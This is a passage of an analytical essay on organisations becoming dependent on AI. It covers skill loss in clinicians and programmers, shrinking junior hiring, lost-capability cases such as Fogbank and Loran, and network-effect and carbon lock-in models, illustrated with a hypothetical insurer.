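The pilots' results also make the Polish fall look more like a lapse of attention than a loss of ability. Spotting a growth on a screen is closer to scanning instruments, a skill the pilots retained, than to navigating without a map. A doctor used to waiting for a marker to appear could presumably start looking carefully again quite soon, while someone who has lost the habit of thinking several steps ahead might need longer. This is a guess based on comparing two very different professions, and 16 pilots is a small sample.

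### Programmers who learned with AI

People can only recover a skill they once had. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers who use AI to do something new also learn how to do it. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with it. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

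The programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower, out of 27, than those without it. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because people working without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. AI didn't clearly save time, though everyone who had it finished both exercises and four of the 26 people without it did not.

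Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
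| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Programmers who asked AI to explain things did about as well as those who had no AI, and took only a few minutes longer than those who handed all the work to it. This suggests that employers don't need to ban AI from training. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working. Those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn, so telling everyone to do the same might help less.

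The quiz came straight after the exercises, so it doesn't show what anyone would know after a year in a job. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which need fewer questions from the user than the chat assistant they tested. The result is also hard to extend beyond the laboratory. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it, but exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so AI might not be the reason.

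### Fewer jobs for young workers

Junior workers can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the top two fifths of this ranking and grew by about 10% in the other three.

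For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were later about 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and overall employment has not collapsed. Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

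We would expect this if AI were doing junior work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. They tested several other explanations.

| Other explanation | What the data show |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Allowing for them hardly changes the gap, which kept growing after rates peaked |
| Remote work | Allowing for it reduces the gap only a little, although Lambert and Schindler found a much larger effect in other data |
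| Worse education during the pandemic | Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9 |
| The end of a pandemic hiring boom | Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, so the boom's end explains less than half of the fall |

Education is the hardest of these to separate from AI. AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so it can probably do much of the work in occupations that employ many graduates. Controlling for education may therefore remove part of AI's effect along with the effect of disrupted schooling.

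The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem, because it contains too many large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a national survey, which could be due to chance. Some young people may be learning the same work at small new firms that the payroll data largely miss. AI probably accounts for some of the decline, but no one yet knows how much.

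### A three-year gap in the skill pipeline

Even a real fall in junior hiring takes a long time to produce a shortage of experts. Suppose an insurer has 200 experts who assess serious injuries, a job that takes eight years of training. Ten retire every year, and ten trainees start every January to replace them. The insurer decides that AI will soon do this work and takes on no trainees from 2027 through 2029.

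The number of experts doesn't change for years, because the people who started by 2026 continue to qualify until January 2034. The trainees the insurer never hired would have qualified in 2035, 2036 and 2037, so by 2037 it is short of 30 experts. The table compares an insurer that realises in 2030 that it still needs experts with one that restarts normal hiring that year but does nothing more until it notices the shortage. Both make up the gap by taking on 20 trainees a year for three years.

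| January | Experts if it doubles its intake from 2030 | Experts if it doubles its intake from 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 200 | 200 |
| 2035 | 190 | 190 |
| 2036 | 180 | 180 |
| 2037 | 170 | 170 |
| 2038 | 180 | 170 |
| 2040 | 200 | 170 |
| 2044 | 200 | 180 |
| 2046 | 200 | 200 |

Even the insurer that acts in 2030 can't avoid the shortage, because no one who starts training that year can qualify before 2038. Its shortfall totals 90 expert-years, where one expert-year means being one expert short for one year. If it waits until it notices the shortage, the total rises to 270.

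An insurer that spends money on training in 2035 cannot produce people who started in 2027. It can pay some experts to delay retirement or hire them from competitors, much as Ford recruited some of its veteran engineers from suppliers. But if most insurers stopped training at the same time, they would be bidding for the same people. Doubling the number of trainees also takes more of the remaining experts' time, since they have to teach.

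The shortage may never matter, because AI has improved quickly and by 2035 could be assessing serious injuries better than any of these experts. The insurer would then have saved the cost of training people it didn't need. But it has to decide in 2027, before it can know this, and it can't fully reverse the decision in 2030. The real figures on young workers start in late 2022. In a profession with eight years of training, the people whom employers didn't hire in 2023 would have qualified in 2031, so healthy employment among experienced workers today is weak evidence that the profession is still training enough replacements.

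### Working without AI

*The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that developers of military and automated systems have struggled for decades to maintain people's rarely used skills at a reasonable cost. After the Polish study, experts called for regular practice without AI, along with training and monitoring of doctors' performance, according to The Decoder.

Doctors at the Polish centres in effect already had regular practice, since they did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) in the second period without AI. If AI caused the fall in detection, doing almost half the work without it wasn't enough to prevent that. If something else caused the fall, the study gives no reason to think the doctors needed the practice. Either way, the study offers little support for setting aside one day a week to practise without AI. The Norwegian doctors' complete break lasted longer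 and ended with no clear loss, but that trial didn't compare them with doctors who took no break.

Practising without AI on real patients can also harm them. Budzyń's team cites a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a doctor did 100 of 1,000 colonoscopies a year without AI, about eight patients would leave with adenomas that the doctor would have found with it. The practice would do little harm to patients of doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who did no better with AI. Insurers can avoid this problem by asking handlers to decide old claims again, which affects no customers.

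People told to work without AI may not comply. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers solved this by switching recruitment platforms and checking recordings of participants' screens. Employees might resent that kind of monitoring.

A less demanding approach is to keep people thinking while they use AI. Casner's team suggested that pilots' mental skills may depend on how actively they follow the flight when the automation is on. For instance, a claims handler could write down a decision before seeing the model's. This takes longer than approving the model's answer, but it gives the handler practice on every claim and shows how often the handler and the model disagree. Budzyń and colleagues list such techniques among the remedies that researchers should test,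 so their benefit for skill is still unproven.

### Protected junior posts

An employer can keep developing skilled staff by hiring trainees even when AI could do their work. Suppose each of the insurer's trainees costs £30,000 a year more than their work is worth. If the insurer had kept hiring ten a year, the net cost by the end of 2029 would have been £1.8 million, for 60 years of trainees' time (ten people for three years, ten for two and ten for one).

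If there is a 0.7 probability that AI becomes good enough to replace the experts, the insurer expects to waste 0.7 × £1.8 million = £1.26 million on the posts. There is a 0.3 probability that the posts prevent a shortage of 90 expert-years. They are worth funding if that shortage would cost the insurer more than £1.26 million ÷ 0.3 = £4.2 million, or about £47,000 per missing expert-year. This is a low threshold, given that the experts take eight years to train. The rest of the training cost doesn't affect the comparison much, because an insurer that needed the experts would have to pay it sooner or later.

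An insurer might still refuse, because a rival that trains nobody can hire its trainees as soon as they qualify. A professional body or government could spread the cost among firms by charging all of them and paying those that train. But protected posts preserve skill only if the trainees do the difficult thinking. Ten juniors could fill the posts for eight years without becoming experts if they hand every case to a model, like the programmers who had AI write all their code.

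### Testing for lost skill

Regular tests can reveal a loss of skill while there are still people able to teach, but they can't restore the skill, and they need a lot of data. Budzyń's team had too few colonoscopies per doctor to judge individuals reliably, and most hospitals would have the same difficulty. If a doctor finds adenomas in 28 of 100 unaided colonoscopies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 37%, so a fall of six points would be too small to detect. A hospital would have to combine the results of many doctors or test each of them on the same set of recorded examinations with known answers.

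Which tasks an employer tests matters as much as how many. Casner's pilots would have passed a test of flying by hand, and the programmers' scores differed least on reading code. An employer should therefore test whether people can notice that something is wrong without a model pointing it out. In an insurance office, the test cases would be the difficult files that staff put aside during a short fallback exercise.

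## Rebuilding lost know-how and backup systems

By the time a test shows that nobody can do a job any more, the people who could have taught it may already have left. AI has not been in wide use long enough to show what happens then, but older technologies provide examples. The United States stopped making a material for its nuclear warheads and later needed more of it. Governments also closed a radio navigation system that some of them later wanted back.

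### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in several American warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. Its composition is secret. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989, and in the 1990s the government dismantled most of the plant, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed new Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

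The NNSA recognised the danger and sensibly planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case both failed. But the new plant opened about a year late, partly because the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and set up the equipment. The agency moved money from the pilot plant to other warheads. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review after an earlier warhead programme, the NNSA had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

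In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, the agency found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority for all its laboratories and factories, but still finished the first warhead a year late, in September 2008.

Producing usable Fogbank took about eight years from the time the problem was recognised, but relearning the process took only part of that time. The NNSA initially estimated that two years of trial runs in the new plant would be enough. This was about right, since the plant opened around the spring of 2006 and successful production began in the spring of 2008. Most of the other six years went on planning and construction. This supports the view of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, that bad management did at least as much damage as the lack of trained staff.

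GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Fixing production took $22 million, and the substitute, which the agency had revived in 2007, took $23 million. The other $24 million kept the Texas warhead assembly plant on standby for a year and its technicians in practice. (Some accounts give $92 million, which counts the substitute twice.) The $69 million excludes the cost of the new Fogbank plant and the trouble caused to the Navy, which had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited.

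### An ingredient nobody had noticed

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, explained the production failures in a 2009 article called *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The original purification method left behind an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure. A later step depended on that change, but no one had recorded, tested or controlled it. The new plant's Fogbank was worse because its ingredients were purer. Once the engineers understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity they needed, added it and monitored the amount.

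The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blamed its problems on the ordinary difficulty of starting complex production from scratch, made worse by retirements. It also claimed that the new material was at least as good as the old. The agency was defending itself against GAO, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The NNSA could have followed its recipe correctly and still failed, because the recipe had always been incomplete.

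Some people cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads that didn't need such materials. But *Curating the Stockpile*, by the pro-disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, concluded from the Los Alamos article that production had only needed more emphasis. That seems too optimistic, since the agency's top-priority effort still missed its deadline.

### Tacit knowledge

Much of what experienced staff know is also missing from their manuals. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define it as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. People pass it on by working together. For example, a claims handler may be able to hear that a caller is reading from a script but be unable to say what gave the caller away.

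In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers to argue that knowledge of how to design them can disappear. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them, even with the documents at hand. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi gave an example of how easily experts underestimate this kind of work. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos during the war because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

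Fogbank only partly fits this argument. The retired makers took tacit knowledge with them, but nobody had known about the impurity's role, so they could not have explained it to a successor even if the NNSA had kept the whole team on. They might, however, have kept using the old purification method, which would have worked without anyone knowing why. Keeping a process running can therefore preserve details that its staff don't know about and its records don't include.

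An office can also depend on something it has never noticed. Suppose an insurer's old claims department took two days to type in each claim. Brokers often sent the same claim twice, and the second copy usually arrived within those two days, so the typist saw both and threw one away. Years later, the insurer gives up its AI model and rebuilds the department from the old manual, with faster software. It starts paying some claims twice because staff now process the first copy before the second arrives, and the manual doesn't mention that the old delay helped typists catch duplicates.

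### Loran

Loran was a network of powerful radio transmitters on land. Its stations sent out pulses at precisely known times, and a ship's receiver measured the difference between the arrival times of pulses from two stations. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a difference of 100 millionths of a second meant the ship was 30 kilometres closer to one station than to the other. This placed the ship somewhere on a curve. A third station gave a second curve, and the ship was where the two curves crossed.

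Satellite navigation systems such as GPS are more accurate than Loran and work worldwide, so Loran came to look redundant. But GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and a cheap transmitter can drown them out. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center warned in 2001 that transport was coming to depend on a signal that was easy to disrupt. Bradford Parkinson, who had led the development of GPS, later chaired an independent panel that unanimously recommended keeping an improved version, enhanced Loran, as a backup for 20 years. The government still switched off the American Loran signal in February 2010, expecting to save about $190 million over five years.

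Britain, by contrast, wanted to continue. It had begun an enhanced service for ships off its east coast in 2014, but a ship needs signals from several stations to find its position, and some of those stations were in other countries. When France and Norway decided to shut down their transmitters, Britain ended its navigation service too, at the end of 2015. One British station kept transmitting, but on its own it could provide only accurate time.

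Interference with satellite signals has since become common around the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Middle East. In spring 2024 Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for about a month, because landing there required GPS. Flights resumed once the airport introduced a landing procedure that used ground equipment. Most airports had kept such procedures, so their flights continued.

Getting a national backup again has taken much longer. In 2018 the US Congress ordered a land-based alternative to GPS timing within two years, subject to funding, but none was in place by the deadline. The British government announced about £70 million for enhanced Loran in late 2025, ten years after the closure. Even a complete set of transmitters would not restore the old system, because ships threw out their receivers when the signal stopped and manufacturers had no reason to keep making them. Owners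 will need to buy new equipment to use the signal.

### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy had an easier time restoring an old skill. In the late 1990s, the Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The Navy resumed teaching it to ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy brought the subject back in 2015, largely out of concern about relying on GPS.

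Merchant officers had never stopped learning celestial navigation, because international training rules require it, and publishers still produced the almanacs. The Navy therefore had teachers and books to draw on and needed no one else's cooperation. But the academy's new lessons lasted only a few hours. An officer who has taken them knows how the method works but probably couldn't match a 1970s navigator who used it every night.

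| | Fogbank | Loran | Celestial navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had gone | Experienced makers and the main plant | The signal, receivers and users | Regular teaching in the Navy |
| What was left | A pilot plant and a few records | The design, and some stations | Books, instruments and merchant officers |
| The return | About eight years, and at least $69 million | British funding ten years after closure | Teaching resumed within about 20 years, at little cost |

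### The cost of upkeep and the cost of rebuilding

The figures don't clearly show that the NNSA should have kept the Fogbank plant open. About 17 years passed between the last original batch and the opening of the new plant, and $69 million spread over that period is about $4 million a year. Keeping the old plant and its staff would have been cheaper only if it cost less than that, plus a share of whatever the new plant cost. The only upkeep figure GAO gives is $24 million for a single year of standby at the Texas plant, a different and probably larger operation. Closing the line may have been reasonable. It is harder to defend letting the staff go without having them write down what they did, which would have cost far less than keeping the plant open or rebuilding the capability later.

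Loran's upkeep can be judged only as insurance. Closing it was expected to save $38 million a year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of interference serious enough to need the backup. Keeping Loran is then worthwhile if it would prevent more than $760 million of damage each time ($38 million ÷ 0.05). A government that thinks the damage would be smaller should close it, although serious interference might still occur afterward.

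The amount of notice matters as much as the cost of rebuilding. The NNSA knew in 2000 that it would need Fogbank by 2007, so it could plan to rebuild, and with better management it might have finished on time. Jamming doesn't come with seven years' notice, and a backup that takes five years to rebuild can't help in the emergency that makes people want it, however cheap it is to rebuild. An insurer that expects to stop using AI gradually could therefore let some of its fallback lapse and rebuild it later, but it needs to keep the part it would use if a government withdrew its model in an evening, as happened with Fable 5.

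### What carries over to AI

Most office work should be easier to recover than Fogbank. Only one plant made Fogbank, its secrecy ruled out hiring from a competitor, and the United States had stopped the nuclear tests that would have shown whether a substitute worked. An insurer rebuilding its claims department could hire from hundreds of other insurers and check the department's work against real cases every day. Unlike Loran, the department could also reopen without waiting for others to do the same, as long as customers and brokers can still send claims that a person can read.

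An organisation can also destroy its ability to work without AI unintentionally. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that disarmament would be hardest to reverse if states took apart the whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and let tacit knowledge fade. An insurer does much the same when it cancels its old software, stops training claims handlers and comes to think of claims as a computing problem.

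AI might also preserve what staff know, and the makers of Fogbank had no comparable way to do this. Los Alamos National Laboratory is trying it with Terrier, a chatbot described in the laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) that searches more than two million classified documents and answers with passages from them. The laboratory calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue its eight decades of papers. It has also made more than 100 videos of experts, many close to retirement, explaining how they made their decisions.

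Terrier can find only what somebody recorded. It should be valuable for plutonium cores, because the factory that made them documented every step in detail, but it would have been much less useful for Fogbank. Easier access also hasn't removed the need for long training. The laboratory estimates that a new package of online material saves each member of one warhead team 55 hours of searching. But a physicist there says it takes five to ten years to become truly productive in weapons design.

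An AI model that works alongside people could record more than a manual does. If an insurer's model was given every claim, letter and decision for two years before the claims handlers left, it might learn patterns the handlers could never have put into words. But that knowledge would then be in the system the insurer may one day have to give up. Before it could be part of a fallback, people would have to learn it by asking the model for explanations, as Shen and Tamkin's more successful learners did. The insurer should also keep a large set of old claims and their outcomes outside the model, so that a new team could practise on them and compare its decisions with the old ones. If the decisions differed, the team would at least know that the manual was missing something.

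## Network effects and leaving together

An insurer can rebuild its claims department without anyone's permission, but it may lose money if its competitors keep using AI. The cost of going back then depends on how many others do so at the same time. A network effect is a change in the value of using something as more people use it. Such effects can keep people using a product even when most of them would prefer that everyone stop, as researchers found with social media.

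### What students would pay for everyone to quit

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Each student made a series of choices between keeping the account and closing it for a given sum. A computer would later draw an offer at random, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if she had been willing to accept less. She had no reason to exaggerate, because asking for too much could only make her miss an offer she would have been glad to take.

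On average, student users wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while everyone else stayed. But the average user was willing to pay to have the accounts of all participating students at their university closed, including their own.

| | Payment needed to leave alone | Payment needed if everyone leaves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok users | $55 | −$24 | $79 |
| Instagram users | $47 | −$6 | $53 |

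The difference measures the harm of being left out. Let u(1, X) be a student's benefit from using the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) her benefit from not using it. If nobody uses it, her benefit is zero. She therefore loses u(1, X) − u(0, X) if she leaves alone, and u(1, X) if everyone leaves. The first loss minus the second is −u(0, X), the harm to her as a non-user when others stay. On these averages, a student with TikTok is $24 worse off than if nobody had it, but she would be $79 worse off as the only one without it, so she keeps it.

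About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave. The median Instagram user wanted about $10 in compensation, so a large minority of Instagram users were trapped, but the typical one was not. Students still valued map apps when everyone would lose them, which suggests that their answers about social media didn't just reflect a dislike of phones or technology companies.

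The exact sums are less reliable. No joint exit took place, because it required two thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused the Instagram study were less likely to want a world without Instagram. In a plain survey question, only 33% of the TikTok users preferred a world without the app, according to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same team. A four-week break may be more appealing than a permanent one. Some of the researchers also founded Nomo, a company that organises joint breaks from social media, so they have an interest in the result.

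### A hundred rivals

Firms can be in the same position as these students, and some writers fear that competition could trap whole societies in a similar way. Suppose an insurer with 100 rivals earns 8 million a year if it uses AI. Without AI it earns 10 million, less 0.04 million for each rival that uses AI, because those rivals answer faster and win some of its customers. All the insurers face the same figures.

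If all 100 rivals use AI, an insurer that leaves alone earns 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 6, which is less than the 8 it earns by staying, so it stays. If all the insurers leave, each earns 10. An insurer loses 2 by leaving alone and gains 2 if they all leave together. The difference of 4 is how much the rivals' use of AI lowers the earnings of an insurer without it.

An insurer gains by leaving alone only if fewer than 50 of its rivals use AI, because with 50 it would earn 10 − 0.04 × 50 = 8, the same as it earns with AI. But only 52 of the 101 insurers have to agree to leave together. Each would then have 49 rivals on AI and earn 8.04. Any of the others would earn 8.08 by leaving too, so they should follow. Once all had left, nobody would have to enforce the agreement, because an insurer that went back to AI would earn 8 instead of 10.

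Keeping every firm off AI would be harder if AI were most profitable for a firm whose rivals didn't use it. Suppose an insurer with AI earns 11, less 0.03 for each rival that also uses it. When everyone uses AI, each insurer still earns 8, and one that stops on its own still earns 6. But if everyone stopped, any insurer could go back to AI and earn 11 instead of 10. The others would follow until all were earning 8 again. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by using AI whatever the others do, although all would do better if none used it. An agreement to stop would therefore need inspections and penalties.

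The students seem closer to this second case. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked users how much they would need to be paid to leave if all the other participants had been asked to leave too. They still wanted $39 on average for TikTok and $37 for Instagram, so many would have been tempted to stay after their friends had gone. The researchers conclude that helping people coordinate might not be enough to end the trap.

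Both versions of the insurance example leave out the cost of rebuilding the claims departments. If rebuilding cost each insurer 6 million, the extra 2 million a year would take three years to cover it.

### How a market gets locked in

A market can reach this point even if everyone in it chooses sensibly. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how with a model he set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Each buyer also gains from choosing what earlier buyers chose, perhaps because wider use has led to improvements.

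| Buyer | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| Type S | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of earlier buyers of each technology, and r and s are the gains that type R and type S buyers get from each earlier buyer of the technology they choose. The other terms are the buyer's own preferences. Type R buyers prefer A, so aR is greater than bR, and type S buyers prefer B, so aS is less than bS. A type S buyer still chooses A once its lead, nA − nB, exceeds (bS − aS) ÷ s. From then on every newcomer chooses A, and the lead keeps growing. If a few more type S buyers had happened to arrive early, B could have won instead.

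For example, suppose some insurers value an AI claims system at 6 and a human claims department at 10. Each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to the value of the method it chose, because brokers adapt their paperwork to that method. These insurers switch to AI once it leads the human department by more than (10 − 6) ÷ 0.5 = 8 adopters. When the lead is 10, AI is worth 1 more to them than the department, so a subsidy slightly above 1 for the department would win them back. When the lead is 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 46. Arthur accordingly warned that small subsidies would not revive a technology that had lost, while large ones could drive out the winner.

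Arthur's buyers choose once and never switch, so his model explains why newcomers stop choosing B but doesn't show how hard it would be for existing users to leave A. Lock-in also requires the gains from adoption to keep growing. Arthur notes that if they level off, both technologies can survive. The gains may well level off in insurance, where brokers would probably benefit little when a thousandth insurer adopts the same method.

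### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example of lock-in. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that its dominance was an accident of history and that better layouts had lost out. Arthur tells a similar story. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters to stop his machine's typing bars from jamming. Remington produced about a thousand of the machines, employers bought them, typists learned the layout and schools taught it. August Dvorak invented a reportedly faster layout in 1932, but it never caught on.

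*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) examined records of typing experiments, among other sources, and found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. People kept repeating the claim that it was. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) found the claim in a Harvard Law Review article and in a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation of Arthur's mathematics, also treats QWERTY's inferiority as fact.

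Liebowitz and Margolis's objection removes QWERTY as the favourite example of a worse technology winning, but it doesn't refute the model, which shows only that this can happen. Even if QWERTY and Dvorak were equally good, a typist who had learned Dvorak would have struggled to find an office that used it. The difficulty of abandoning a technology that others still use is one more reason not to treat an organisation's continued use of AI as proof that AI is the better choice.

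### Hiring, coursework and software teams

AI can create the same problem wherever one person's output becomes another person's workload, or the standard by which other people's work is judged. Suppose a recruiter can read 200 applications a week and used to receive 150. Applicants start writing their letters with AI, and she now receives 900. She can't read them all, so she uses AI to sort them. She can't easily stop while applicants keep using AI, and applicants have little reason to stop when someone who gives it up might send five applications while competitors send fifty. But an employer could change the rules for everyone, for example by replacing the letter with a short supervised task.

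Coursework is similar if a teacher grades essays against each other, because a student who writes without AI may get a lower mark than classmates who use it but understand less. The teacher can remove this pressure for the whole class by setting a supervised exam, but the exam won't teach students the skills they never learned.

A manager can also make it hard for individuals to stop using AI. The Pentagon official who no longer accepts work unless his staff have run it through AI has made it very hard for any one of them to stop alone, but he could let them all stop by changing his rule.

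In a software team, the amount of code that colleagues produce with AI can make it hard for one programmer to give up AI alone. Suppose each programmer in a large team uses AI to write five changes a day and review five by colleagues. If one of them gives up AI, a change takes her two hours to write and one hour to review. In an eight-hour day, she spends five hours on reviews and has time to write only 1.5 changes. If the whole team gave up AI, there would be less to review, and each programmer could write and review about 2.7 changes a day (8 ÷ 3).

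She therefore loses 3.5 changes a day if she leaves alone, while each programmer loses about 2.3 if the team leaves together. Unlike many of the students, the programmers would still lose something by leaving together. But a manager who estimated that loss from one programmer's attempt to leave alone would overestimate it by about half.

### When quality falls as use spreads

The examples so far assume that AI's work stays equally good as more people use it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, drops that assumption. The dilemma is whether to check AI's work or simply accept it. Accepting it saves each person time, but if everyone does so, errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma and adapts Arthur's equation to describe the value of accepting AI's work:

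U(n) = P(n) ÷ C + r × n

Here n is the number of people who delegate in this way, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort each person puts in, and r is the gain a person gets for each other user who does the same. Quality falls with every additional user in the equation, but Hila allows in the text for it to rise at first and fall only after use passes a threshold.

Suppose quality is 20 − 0.1n, where n is the number of users, effort is 2 and r is 0.06. The first user gets a value of about 10. With 100 users, quality has halved to 10, but each user gets 10 ÷ 2 + 0.06 × 100 = 11. Delegating has become more attractive even though the work is worse, because the gain from doing the same as others has grown by about 6, while the drop in quality has reduced each user's value by about 5.

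Hila presents a model without field data and doesn't estimate any of its quantities. The equation also gives only the value of delegating. To show that people are trapped, it would need to include the value of continuing to check AI's work when others don't. Hila argues outside the equation that someone who keeps checking falls behind, which is plausible where employers reward speed but less so where a firm can lose its licence over one missed error. Hila proposes that small groups agree on standards by talking, and that institutions impose disclosure rules and audits on larger groups. These remedies would return people to checking AI's work, which is a smaller step than ending reliance on it.

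### How to measure the gap

An assessor could adapt the students' questions for staff or firms. What would you need to be paid to work without AI for four weeks while everyone else kept using it? What would you need if the others had been asked to stop too? What would you need, or be willing to pay, for everyone to stop, including you? The first answer minus the third is how much more it costs to stop alone than to stop together. The second shows whether people would be tempted to keep using AI when others stop.

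Firms' answers may be less honest than the students', since real payments to firms would be expensive and a firm that expects regulation has a reason to exaggerate its costs. An experiment inside an organisation would be more reliable. A company with 40 software teams could choose ten at random and have one member of each work without AI for six weeks. Everyone in another ten teams would stop using it, and the remaining 20 teams would carry on as before. Comparing each of the first two groups with the third would show the loss when one person stops alone and when a whole team stops together.

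This experiment would not measure the effect of competition from other companies. An insurer could estimate that effect by handling claims without AI in one region and counting the customers it loses to rivals. It would still have to guess how many of those customers would have stayed if the rivals had also stopped using AI.

The size of the gap affects what an organisation should spend money on. If leaving is expensive even when everyone does it, the organisation needs a better fallback, such as more trained staff. If most of the cost comes from being the only one to leave, training will help less than a rule that covers everyone. A manager can make such a rule for a team. Competing insurers would probably need a regulator to make it, because agreeing to stop using AI might break competition law. The experiment could also show how much enforcement the rule would need. If members of the ten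 teams that stopped together secretly go back to AI, a rule without inspections is unlikely to last.

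## AI data centres and the methods of carbon lock-in analysis

If every insurer agreed to stop using AI, the data centres that ran their models would remain, and the owners would still have loans to repay and electricity contracts to honour. Energy researchers have studied this problem in coal plants, which can run for decades after better alternatives appear. They call it carbon lock-in, and they have ways to estimate how long equipment will keep running and what it would take to retire it early. Some of these methods also work for data centres.

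### Why energy systems are hard to change

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, tried to explain why countries kept burning so much fossil fuel when engineers had apparently found ways to save both energy and money. He argued that technologies and institutions develop together and then support each other. A petrol car, for example, depends on roads, service stations, and the companies and public bodies that manage them. Unruh called such a combination a techno-institutional complex.

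As in Arthur's model of competing technologies, early luck can help a technology reach this position. In 1885 the petrol engine looked less promising than steam or electricity because it was dirtier, noisier and more dangerous. But petrol was then a very cheap by-product of making kerosene, and steam cars lost the horse troughs where they had taken on water. As sales of petrol cars grew, factories spread their fixed costs over more cars, manufacturers learned from experience, buyers became confident that the technology would last, and network effects helped too. Unruh describes the resulting lock-in as persistent but not permanent. His argument is a narrative without a formal model, so we can't use it to predict how long a particular technology will last.

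*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) describes three types of lock-in. Infrastructural and technological lock-in comes from long-lived equipment such as power plants and pipelines. Institutional lock-in comes from laws, governments and organisations, and behavioural lock-in from habits and social norms. The three reinforce each other, so an attempt to weaken one can strengthen resistance elsewhere. For example, if a government plans to close a coal plant, the surrounding town may start to campaign for coal.

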